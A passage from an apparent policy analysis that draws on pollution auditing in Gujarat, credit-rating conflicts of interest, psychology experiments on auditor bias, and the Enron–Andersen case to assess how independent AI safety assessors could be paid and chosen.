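Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. If plants had paid into a pool but still chosen their auditors, they could have kept choosing lenient ones. If the researchers had assigned auditors but kept the old price, the fee would not have covered the cost of taking samples. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fees and gone on inventing readings, or passed some of the extra money back to the plant. Back-checks would have been a weaker deterrent if auditors had still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients.

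The timing of the accuracy payments partly separates their effect from that of the other changes. In the first year, before pay depended on accuracy, auditors in the treatment group already reported more pollution than those in the control group. Assignment, the higher flat fee and back-checks together therefore had an effect without accuracy pay. Reported pollution then fell gradually as plants became cleaner, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began.

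This suggests that the bonus made auditors even more honest, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because every auditor in the treatment group became eligible for the bonus at the same time. The researchers also explained the scoring formula to each auditor by applying it to that auditor's first-year readings, so some auditors may have improved because they knew that someone could see how inaccurate they had been.

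Back-checks may also have improved accuracy by themselves. Audit firms whose clients had recently been back-checked became more accurate at control plants, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might visit those plants too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The Gujarat trial therefore provides much stronger evidence for the full set of changes than for any single change. An AI developer could pay into a pool and still choose its assessor, as Anthropic has proposed, but the trial did not test that arrangement.

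### What the regulator adopted

The Board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the Board then introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state. As of 2019, the Board had not introduced on-site back-checks, and officials read the auditors' reports themselves instead. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suspects a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

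| | Before the trial | During the trial | After the 2015 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The plant | A pool raised for the study | The plant |
| Who selects? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The Board's software, at random |
| Who sets the price? | The plant and the auditor | Researchers | Fixed in advance |
| Who checks the checker? | The Board, mostly on paper | Engineering colleges, on site | The Board, on paper |

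In the reformed system, the plant pays its auditor but does not choose it. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports how accurate the audits have been since 2015, and the Board would find it hard to know without back-checks. India's national auditor later found that the audit reports were not public and left out data on chimney emissions, according to Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning*. The national auditor thought that leaving out the emissions data defeated the purpose of the audits.

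Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, two other Indian states, consulted on similar schemes but did not adopt them. Neither state had a system of private auditors to reform, and plants there continued to certify their own compliance.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned at random, while rule 14 leaves the size of audit fees and the method of payment to later guidelines. Other clauses refer to audits that a company assigns to an auditor itself, so it isn't clear how much choice companies will keep. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* cites the Gujarat trial and calls for pooled payment and strong penalties for misreporting. The ministry's rules provide for suspending or banning dishonest auditors, but they don't include routine back-checks like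 those in the trial.

### Paying without choosing

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, by Pensamiento and Valdés, reports a laboratory experiment that separated payment from selection more cleanly. The experiment concerned social audits, which assess how responsibly a company's suppliers behave, for example towards their workers. Some participants played firms that could be good or bad. Others played auditors, who saw imperfect evidence about a firm and reported which type they thought it was. The auditor always received 60 tokens. In one version the firm chose and paid the auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did neither.

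In the first study, of 100 auditors, those whom the firm both chose and paid gave a good report 74% of the time, compared with 60% when the firm only paid and 64% when it did neither. Payment alone therefore did not make auditors lenient. The experiment did not test auditors whom the firm chose but did not pay, so it cannot show whether choice alone would have the same effect as choice and payment together.

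In an online appendix, Pensamiento and Valdés report a second study with weaker results. The three figures were 69%, 64% and 62%, and chance could explain differences of that size. The effect was clearer when the evidence pointed to a bad firm. Auditors then gave a good report 42% of the time if the firm had chosen and paid them, and about 20% of the time in the other two versions. Leniency matters most in these cases, since a good firm would usually pass anyway.

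Firms that could choose their auditor sought lenient ones. They could see how often each auditor had given good reports in earlier rounds, and 85% said they preferred auditors who did so more often. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time were paired with the firm that picked first in 65% of rounds, compared with about 40% or less for stricter auditors.

The participants averaged about 20 years old and played for small sums, with a fee that nobody could change. A real client that pays directly could delay payment, dispute the bill or offer other work, so I expect payment to matter more with such a client than it did in the laboratory. The result therefore applies best to a fixed fee that the client cannot withhold.

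Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, found that auditors in experimental markets broke independence rules less often when investors, rather than managers, had the power to hire and fire them. Investors lose money if they trust a false report, whereas managers may gain from one.

Mandatory rotation forces clients to change auditors, but the client still picks the next one, who has the same reason to please it. Rotation can also make auditors less sceptical of managers, as it did in a laboratory experiment by Piercey and colleagues described by the Isenberg School of Management. Gujarat's old rule that plants must change auditors after three years did not prevent false readings.

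### Auditors who believe their own reports

In the economic models, an assessor knows the truth and decides whether to report it. Psychologists have found that working for one side can also change what people believe is true.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described one such experiment in *Harvard Business Review* in 2002. Students read the same information about a fictional company that was up for sale, and some played the buyer's or seller's auditor. They then estimated the company's value in private, with a reward for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. On average, the sellers' auditors still gave estimates 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did. They had nothing to gain from exaggerating at that point, so they had probably come to believe a figure that suited their client.

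Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, also found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. People's private judgements were consistent with their public ones.

Experienced professionals are also susceptible. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk posed by offenders, using the same case files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. The gap was larger on a checklist that requires judgements about personality than on one based mostly on facts such as age and criminal record.

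The experts had not picked a side, and nobody offered them more money for a helpful score. Random assignment might therefore leave some bias if assessors still thought of the company as their client. An AI assessor's contract could reduce this risk by making a public agency the client, even if the developer paid.

Pensamiento and Valdés looked for the same kind of self-deception and did not find it. Auditors chosen by a firm were no more likely than others to believe the firm was good. They gave it a good report anyway, apparently to return a favour. In the first study, only auditors who felt a strong obligation to the firm showed this extra leniency. The two sets of experiments used different tasks, and an audit could easily involve both self-deception and the returning of favours.

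### When disclosure makes advice worse

Most of the AI laws and standards described earlier rely on assessors to disclose their conflicts. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in 2005 by asking people to guess the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and got advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

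Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about the conflict, and about $24 if the guesser did. Disclosure made the advice more biased, perhaps because advisers expected guessers to discount it or felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, and their average guess rose from about $17 without disclosure to about $18 with it.

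Disclosure can work better when people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest often chose to avoid them. An AI evaluator could likewise turn down shares in a developer to avoid reporting them, but it could not so easily give up the hope of being rehired. Cain, whose dissertation catalogues the shortcomings of disclosure, also argues that its effects depend on the organisation where it takes place.

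Disclosure to a regulator may be more useful than disclosure to the public. The guessers could not check the advice or replace the adviser, but an agency that learned of a conflict could order a second assessment or appoint a different assessor.

### Why penalties do not stop unconscious bias

The false readings in Gujarat were mostly deliberate. An auditor that never took a sample knew that its figure was invented, and auditors reported more truthfully when their financial incentives changed. Penalties deter this kind of dishonesty by raising the cost of exposure, which an auditor weighs against its quasi-rents.

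An assessor that sincerely believes a mistaken report doesn't make that comparison, because it thinks it has nothing to conceal. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. These professionals may also think rules against corruption are meant for other people.

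Penalties could still help a little by making assessors more careful. But rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias in the company-valuation experiment, so it seems better to change the conditions that produce the bias. An agency could choose the assessor, as in Gujarat. Assessors could fix their pass mark before seeing any results, as UMass Chan does for clinical AI, or have a model's answers graded by people who do not know which developer made it. A second team could reach its own conclusion before seeing the first team's report.

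### Pollution readings and judgements about AI risk

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a plant's emissions have a true value that a second person can measure with the same equipment. Some AI tests can also be repeated. If an assessor reports that one version of a model answered 12 of 200 dangerous questions, another team can ask that version the same questions and see whether the result is about the same. Such back-checks could catch an assessor that invented results or skipped tests, provided the developer kept that version available.

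Back-checks would be less useful for judging whether the assessor had chosen the right 200 questions, or whether 12 answers made the model too dangerous to release. Honest experts could disagree about both. The forensic experts also showed more bias in these kinds of judgement, so client pressure could do the most harm where back-checks are least able to detect it.

A back-check can sometimes prove that a model is dangerous, for example by getting it to give working instructions for a weapon. This would show that the first team had missed something, but not whether it had been lenient, careless or unlucky. Suppose a good team misses a given weakness 30% of the time and a lenient team misses it 50% of the time. The good team would still miss at least two out of four weaknesses about a third of the time, so four back-checks could not reliably distinguish the two teams, though a hundred probably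 could. The Gujarat researchers had thousands of readings from hundreds of plants, whereas an assessor of frontier models may complete only a few assessments a year.

The small number of developers also weakens random assignment. An auditor in Gujarat had little reason to please a plant that it might never visit again. If five developers shared four assessors, each assessor would soon be assigned to the same developer again, and its staff might hope for a job there. Random assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing a strict assessor.

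Even accurate readings can mislead if the assessed party prepares for them. Plants in both groups knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. A developer could give its assessor a version of a model with stricter safeguards than the one it sells. Assigning assessors at random doesn't prevent this, so an AI assessor would also need the right to test the released product without warning.

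## Credit ratings before and after borrowers began to pay

Bond rating agencies have a much longer record than the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the companies that issue bonds began to pay instead. Researchers can compare the same agencies before and after the change, and can check old ratings against which borrowers later defaulted (failed to pay what they owed). The changes in who paid were not random, so other factors could explain what each comparison finds.

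### Why borrowers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers with letters. The Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are called "investment grade", and the rest are called "junk".

John Moody published the first ratings, of American railroad bonds, in 1909. They had no legal force, and he based them mostly on public information. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody rated a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on it.

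Regulators later made ratings almost unavoidable. They let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and barred some investors from buying low-rated ones. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, tied its capital rules for brokers to ratings. According to Financial History (2015), the SEC feared that brokers would turn to unreliable agencies, so it created an official category of agencies whose ratings counted. The category immediately included Moody's, S&P and Fitch. *Markets* (White, 2010) describes this reliance on ratings as regulators outsourcing their judgments about the safety of bonds. A company could still sell bonds without a rating, but many of the largest buyers could not easily hold them.

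Agencies originally sold investors books of ratings. Cheap photocopying undermined that business, because one subscriber could copy the ratings for others. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

### The same bonds, with different people paying

For about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P until S&P began charging issuers in July 1974. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared.

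The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a full category. This rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

The comparison with Moody's makes this evidence stronger than a before-and-after study of S&P alone. If the economy had improved in 1974, or if companies had started issuing safer bonds, Moody's ratings should have risen too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as we would expect if S&P was trying to please its new customers.

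But higher ratings could also be more accurate. An issuer that hires an agency can show it confidential plans and accounts, which a subscriber cannot do. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switch and found that when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about companies, those companies tended to earn higher profits later. Issuer-paid agencies also became better and faster at predicting default, relative to investor-paid ones.

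Both findings could be right, since S&P may have learned more about its clients and also rated them more generously. Bonsall's results suggest that bias does not explain the whole rise in ratings. But they explain less well why ratings rose only for bonds where S&P or the issuer had more money at stake, unless those issuers also shared more information. Hiring AI assessors involves the same trade-off between access and bias, because a developer can show them models and records that outsiders never see.

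The 1974 switch also cannot separate the effect of being paid by issuers from the effect of being chosen by them. Issuers became S&P's customers when they began paying for ratings, so S&P gained a new reason to keep them happy at the same time as a new source of money.

### When Fitch became a serious competitor

Moody's and S&P had little competition in rating corporate bonds until Fitch expanded in the late 1990s. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to test whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where Fitch had a larger share. The study measured Fitch's share with about 1.1 million bond ratings from 1995 to 2006, and one of its effects with nearly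 20,000 yearly ratings of companies.

Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, companies' ratings were about 0.19 of a step higher. That is equivalent to about one company in five being rated one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the effect fell to about one in nine, and for individual bonds it was about one in 17.

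Bond prices also followed the ratings less closely, and the ratings became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn think this happened because competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would protect, much as an auditor has less to lose when its other clients are less profitable. They doubt that rating shopping explains it. Moody's and S&P rate nearly every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't avoid a bad rating from them by going to another agency.

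The main threat to this conclusion is that Fitch may have grown in industries where ratings were changing for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising, and they got similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based on its 1995 position. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries in another way and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. A case against competition among AI regulators should therefore not rest on the evidence from Fitch alone.

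Results from other markets vary too. In government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business, which gives some support to Hadfield and Clark's view that government can discipline competing assessors. Becker and Milbourn mention two cases where competition seems to have helped. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market, and stock analysts perform better when they have more competitors. Institutional investors, who use the analysts' recommendations, pay for them indirectly. Competition may work quite differently when assessors are trying to please people who want accuracy rather than a pass.

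### Complex securities before 2008

The worst rating failures involved structured products, which banks made by pooling mortgages or other debts and selling claims on the pool. The claims came in layers called tranches. The top tranche was paid first and usually had an AAA rating, while lower tranches took the first losses. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is one such product, often built from tranches of other pools. When American mortgages began to fail, rating agencies downgraded many of these products. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted more than 11,000 downgrades of securities that had been AAA.

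*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang 2009, a draft of an article published in 2012) uses one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. The agency had a computer model that calculated how much of each CDO was safe enough for an AAA rating. Griffin and Tang's own simple simulation produced results close to the model's, but the agency's ratings differed from the model's results much more. On average, the agency rated an extra 12.1% of each CDO as AAA, beyond what the model calculated, and 84% of its adjustments were upward.

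The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the worst model results. In the worst fifth, the model supported a AAA rating for 43% of the deal, but the agency allowed 69%. In the best fifth, the average adjustment was about zero. The agency also did not apply its own definition of AAA. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met its published limit on default risk. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, those tranches would have averaged BBB.

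An agency can have good reasons to overrule a model, such as an unusually skilled manager or extra insurance. Neither explained the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more. The study shows that the ratings were too high by the agency's own standards, but establishing the motive would take more evidence. Issuers paid for all of these ratings, so the study cannot show what an agency with a different customer would have done.

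*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) provides more direct evidence of motive by comparing two departments within one agency that had different financial incentives. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored the same CDOs afterwards. Later downgrades were more likely where the rating department's assumptions were more generous.

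Issuers could also shop for ratings of structured products, because agencies could not rate a deal without the issuer's confidential data. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which is consistent with issuers picking the most generous agency. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, concluded that shopping alone could not explain the ratings of CDOs. Agencies seem to have moved further from their own models under pressure from a competitor.

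### Better ratings for better customers

If agencies wanted to keep clients, they would have given the most generous ratings to the clients that brought them the most work. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested this with 672 deals that Moody's, S&P and Fitch rated between 1999 and 2011, which gave 1,404 deal-agency pairs. They converted each letter rating into the extra interest that investors usually demanded for it, then averaged these figures across each deal. A lower average means more generous ratings.

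Efing and Hau then tested whether the same issuer got better ratings from the agencies that depended on it more. They measured how much business each issuer gave each agency. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same amount. When the shared business was one standard deviation larger, the average extra interest implied by the agency's ratings was 41% lower, meaning that the ratings were better. Ratings that would normally imply one percentage point of extra interest would instead imply about 0.59 points.

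The favours were larger for complicated deals, where a generous rating is harder to detect, and during the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Both patterns match the economic models. The main doubt is whether issuers gave more work to agencies that already had an honestly favourable opinion of their deals, which would produce the same correlation without any favours. The evidence also comes mostly from European deals, whereas the mortgages that set off the crisis were American.

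Other evidence suggests that agencies did think about their clients while rating them. In a July 2004 memorandum found by the US Justice Department, S&P gave "Client Value Managers", who looked after commercial relationships, a role in discussions of rating criteria. Efing and Hau also quote an SEC finding that an agency was typically paid only if it issued the rating, although it sometimes received a smaller fee for abandoned work. California's ban on contingent fees would prohibit that payment arrangement.

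Agencies have argued that any problem was limited to complex products. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested this on ordinary company loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's rating falls. Disney took out a $2.25 billion loan of this kind in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost up to about $225,000 a year. An agency that rates only the risk of default should ignore this difference.

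Rating agencies were apparently less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade fell by 26%, from about 2.6% per quarter to 1.9%. The effect was stronger for clients likely to be more profitable and when the agency's own rating would decide the interest rate. Herpfer and Maturana followed the same loans over time, so the result does not come merely from healthier companies choosing loans whose interest rate depends on their rating. The pattern also appeared after a collapse in commodity prices that everybody could see, which makes it less likely that companies facing costly downgrades were just better at hiding bad news. Herpfer and Maturana accept that each test has a possible alternative explanation but argue that no single alternative fits them all.

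The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem, since they charged more interest when the agency had a stronger reason to be lenient. Investors who later bought the loans made less allowance for the conflict of interest, and the banks were quicker to sell them the loans where it was worst. Most people who would rely on an AI safety certificate are likely to know even less about the assessor than those investors knew about the rating agency.

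### Ratings that investors pay for

A few agencies still charge investors. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with one of them, Rapid Ratings. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to identify companies at risk of default, even after allowing for its preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies by risk. But the two agencies may also differ in their methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who pays.

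Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, avoided part of this problem by comparing S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began covering them. Egan-Jones began covering different companies at different times. Afterward, S&P's ratings of those companies responded more to changes in risk and contained more new information. Xia thinks S&P became more worried about its reputation once investors could compare its ratings with Egan-Jones's. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and may have chosen those already attracting more scrutiny.

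Becker and Milbourn found almost the reverse with Fitch. New competition from Fitch, which issuers paid, seems to have lowered the quality of ratings, if it had any effect, while competition from Egan-Jones, which investors paid, raised it. A donor-funded AI evaluator that tests models already on sale could have an effect like that of Egan-Jones, by giving readers something to compare with the paid assessor's report.

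However, investors do not always want accurate ratings. An insurer may want to buy a risky bond because it pays more interest, but it must hold extra capital if the bond's rating is low. A generous rating lets it earn the interest without holding the extra capital. Fazeli (2022), in *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones gave better ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially the types that insurers usually buy. Compared with Moody's, it was most generous where a better rating could move a bond into a category with lower capital requirements. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) also concludes that investors' preferences are likely to bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from a company's other investors can counteract this.

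The most recent direct comparison, *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025), found no clear advantage for either payment model. S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Differences between individual agencies can evidently be larger than any difference due to who pays them.

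Becker and Milbourn also cite Covitz and Harrison's study of Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, which found that the agencies' concern for their reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a US think tank, defends payment by issuers and points out that even among mortgage securities in the financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that agencies could still rank the securities in roughly the right order, but not that they put the right ones in the top category, which would matter more to a regulator deciding whether to allow an AI model onto the market.

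### Was 2008 a failure of oversight?

Clark and Hadfield use the rating agencies as an example of private regulation that went wrong, and attribute the agencies' failure in 2008 to weak oversight and too little liability. If they are right, a market in AI regulators could avoid a similar failure if the government supervised the regulators more strictly and they faced a greater risk of being sued.

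A good deal of evidence supports Hadfield and Clark. Congress gave the SEC power to inspect rating agencies only in 2006, and the same law forbade the SEC to regulate their methods. The agencies also defended themselves in court by arguing that ratings were opinions protected by the constitutional right to free speech. Hadfield and Clark would have government audit results, but nobody had that job for credit ratings.

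The 1970s comparison shows that weak oversight can't be the whole explanation. Moody's and S&P worked under the same laws, and oversight was weak both before and after 1974, yet S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's when borrowers began to pay S&P. A strong regulator might still have prevented the rise, since the comparison only shows what happens when an agency changes customers under a weak one.

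The size of the effect better supports Clark and Hadfield. S&P's corporate ratings rose by a fifth of a category in the 1970s, and some of that may reflect better information. The AAA tranches that Griffin and Tang studied were rated about three categories too high. Issuers paid in both cases, so the fee alone can't explain why the second effect was so much larger. Structured products were also harder to understand and came from fewer, larger clients, who controlled the data. Stronger oversight would have had to address all of these problems.

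The evidence on liability is less encouraging. Moody's and S&P both reached large settlements with the US government over their ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their promises of impartiality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies were less reluctant to issue costly downgrades afterwards, and that reluctance stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016. But the settlements concerned a different product and came years after the ratings that led to them, so a quicker and more certain penalty might work better.

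Congress tried to increase rating agencies' liability in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis. The act ended an exemption that had protected agencies from being sued as experts over ratings quoted in official documents for selling bonds. The large agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required those ratings in the documents for some asset-backed bonds, so new sales stalled, and within days SEC staff agreed not to enforce the requirement. A small group of AI assessors could use the same tactic. If developers legally needed an assessment and every qualified assessor refused to accept liability for it, government would be under pressure to give way.

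### The plan to assign rating agencies

In 2010 the Senate adopted an amendment that offered a more direct remedy. Proposed by Al Franken, a Democrat from Minnesota, it called for a board that would choose which agency gave each new structured product its first rating. Investors' representatives would hold most of the seats. Issuers would still pay a reasonable fee but could not pick the agency. The board could assign work by lottery or rotation and consider past accuracy, so an agency could win more business by rating accurately. Issuers could then buy further ratings from agencies they chose themselves.

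This was close to what Duflo and colleagues were testing in Gujarat at the time, except that the assessed party would still pay directly. It also included a plan to judge agencies on their record, which Gujarat's later reform did not.

Negotiators from the House and Senate took the board out of the final act. Section 939F required the SEC to study the idea for two years and then set up an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate. The SEC was supposed to use the Senate's version unless it decided an alternative would be better.

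The study appeared on 18 December 2012. According to Orrick, a law firm, it examined three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing disclosure programme, and other payment methods that would reward agencies for accuracy. It proposed a roundtable for supporters and critics to discuss them. The Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* notes that the study made no definitive recommendation.

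Assignment has drawbacks. A weak agency would receive work it could not have won, and a guaranteed flow of fees might make any agency less careful. Investors might also think the government stood behind a rating because a public board had chosen the agency. Rewarding accuracy would reduce the first two problems, but accuracy is slow to judge because defaults can take many years to appear. These problems do not show that assignment would be worse than letting issuers choose. The SEC held its roundtable in 2013 and never adopted the system, so nobody has tested it on credit ratings.

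### The rules that did change

Rule 17g-5, the disclosure programme in the study, limits the issuer's control over information. A bank that gives confidential data on a structured product to the agency it has hired must make the same data available to other recognised agencies, which can then publish ratings that nobody ordered. In principle this could expose a lenient rating and discourage issuers from shopping for favourable ones. But an agency that does this work earns no fee and may annoy a future client, and agencies had rarely published such ratings by the time of the 2012 study. Access to the data was not enough without money for the analysis, and an AI law that opened developers' records to outside evaluators could have the same problem unless somebody paid the evaluators.

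In 2014 the SEC also barred rating agencies from letting sales considerations influence ratings or letting sales staff take part in them. The rule would cover S&P's Client Value Managers. It may protect analysts from direct pressure, but the agency still loses income if a client leaves, and its analysts know this.

Dodd-Frank was also meant to make a good rating less valuable. UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* describes section 939A, which required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and use other measures of a borrower's reliability. Efing and Hau note that ratings played a role in at least 44 SEC rules in 2008. If fewer rules depend on ratings, issuers have less reason to pay for a high one that investors don't believe. States write most US insurance rules, and Fazeli's study shows that ratings still mattered in insurance. The section 939A remedy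 would be hard to copy in a regulatory market for AI, where the private regulator's approval is meant to have legal force.

The European Union introduced rotation in 2013, but only for re-securitisations, which are products made from other structured products. An agency must generally stop rating new ones from the same source after four years, unless at least four agencies each rate more than a tenth of the market. Issuers of structured products must also hire at least two agencies. The issuer still chooses the replacement agency, as the client did under Gujarat's old rotation rule. Requiring two ratings is also less of a safeguard when the issuer picks both agencies.

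Coffee (2010), a review of the American and European reforms, argued that piecemeal changes could not remove conflicts of interest and that one of the few real alternatives was to make agencies compete for investors' favour. Governments chose piecemeal changes, and as of 2026 issuers still choose and pay the agencies that dominate the market, although these agencies are inspected more closely and disclose more than before the crisis.

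### Bond ratings and AI assessments

Frontier AI developers are more like the banks that issued structured products than ordinary companies that issue bonds. There are few of them, they return to the same assessors, and they control the information needed to assess an unreleased model. An ordinary public company has less power over a rating agency because the agency can usually rate it from published accounts.

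A certificate can also have legal value in both industries, so clients may want one even if nobody believes it. This part of the comparison is weaker where approval is voluntary and has little weight in court, as in California.

Credit ratings differ from private regulation of AI in how people discover mistakes. Default is a public event with a fairly clear definition, and there are enough defaults to show that an agency's AAA bonds fail too often. Becker and Milbourn could test predictions of default with more than 18,000 observations of companies. The evidence still comes slowly, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before the final payment is due.

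Suppose an AI assessor certifies that a model has no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1 in 100. If it certifies five such models and each stays in use for ten years, there is a 60% chance that no catastrophe happens. For an honest and accurate assessor, the chance would be 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show which kind of assessor the government had. The government would need evidence from near misses and repeat tests, and someone would have to pay to collect it.

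## Financial auditing before and after Enron

Public companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, yet investors and lenders rely on the audits. Supporters of private AI assessment often cite this as evidence that a client can pay for an honest check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors under controlled terms, and proposes similar audits for the leading AI developers. But when the United States let companies keep paying their auditors in 2002, it added new rules and a public inspector, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the fees do.

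### What an auditor certifies

A company's managers prepare its accounts. The auditor then tests them, for example by asking customers whether they owe what the company has recorded. It gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules and are free of material errors, meaning those large enough to matter to an investor. The opinion is not a guarantee, and it doesn't cover whether the company is well run or its shares are a good buy. At larger American companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment can't also record it.

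People who rely on a bad audit can sometimes sue the auditor. Investors who buy newly issued shares have the strongest position, because if the audited accounts in the offering documents were false, the auditor must prove that it investigated with reasonable care. Investors who later buy shares on the stock market must usually show that the auditor knew about the deception or was reckless. The company itself can sue for negligence, and if it goes bankrupt, the trustee who takes over can too.

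In 2010, rating agencies refused to accept liability for ratings quoted in offering documents, and the government backed down. Auditors have had the same kind of liability for their audits since 1933 and still sell them, so an assessor can stay in business even when people who never hired it can sue.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these partnerships. In October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. It filed for bankruptcy less than two months later.

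Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America* reports that Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, which made Enron its second-largest American client. Of this, $27 million was for consulting and about $25 million was for the audit. Andersen kept a whole floor of auditors at Enron year-round, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

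In February 2001 senior people at Andersen met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and his earnings from one of the partnerships. Fox News (2015) reported that they also estimated Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and concluded that they could manage the risks. The following month, after Enron complained, Andersen took Carl Bass off the account. Bass was an in-house accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods. The threat of leaving was enough for Enron to get a strict auditor replaced without dismissing the firm.

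When the SEC began asking questions in autumn 2001, Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* reports that the firm surrendered its American licences and that its rivals bought most of its practices. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

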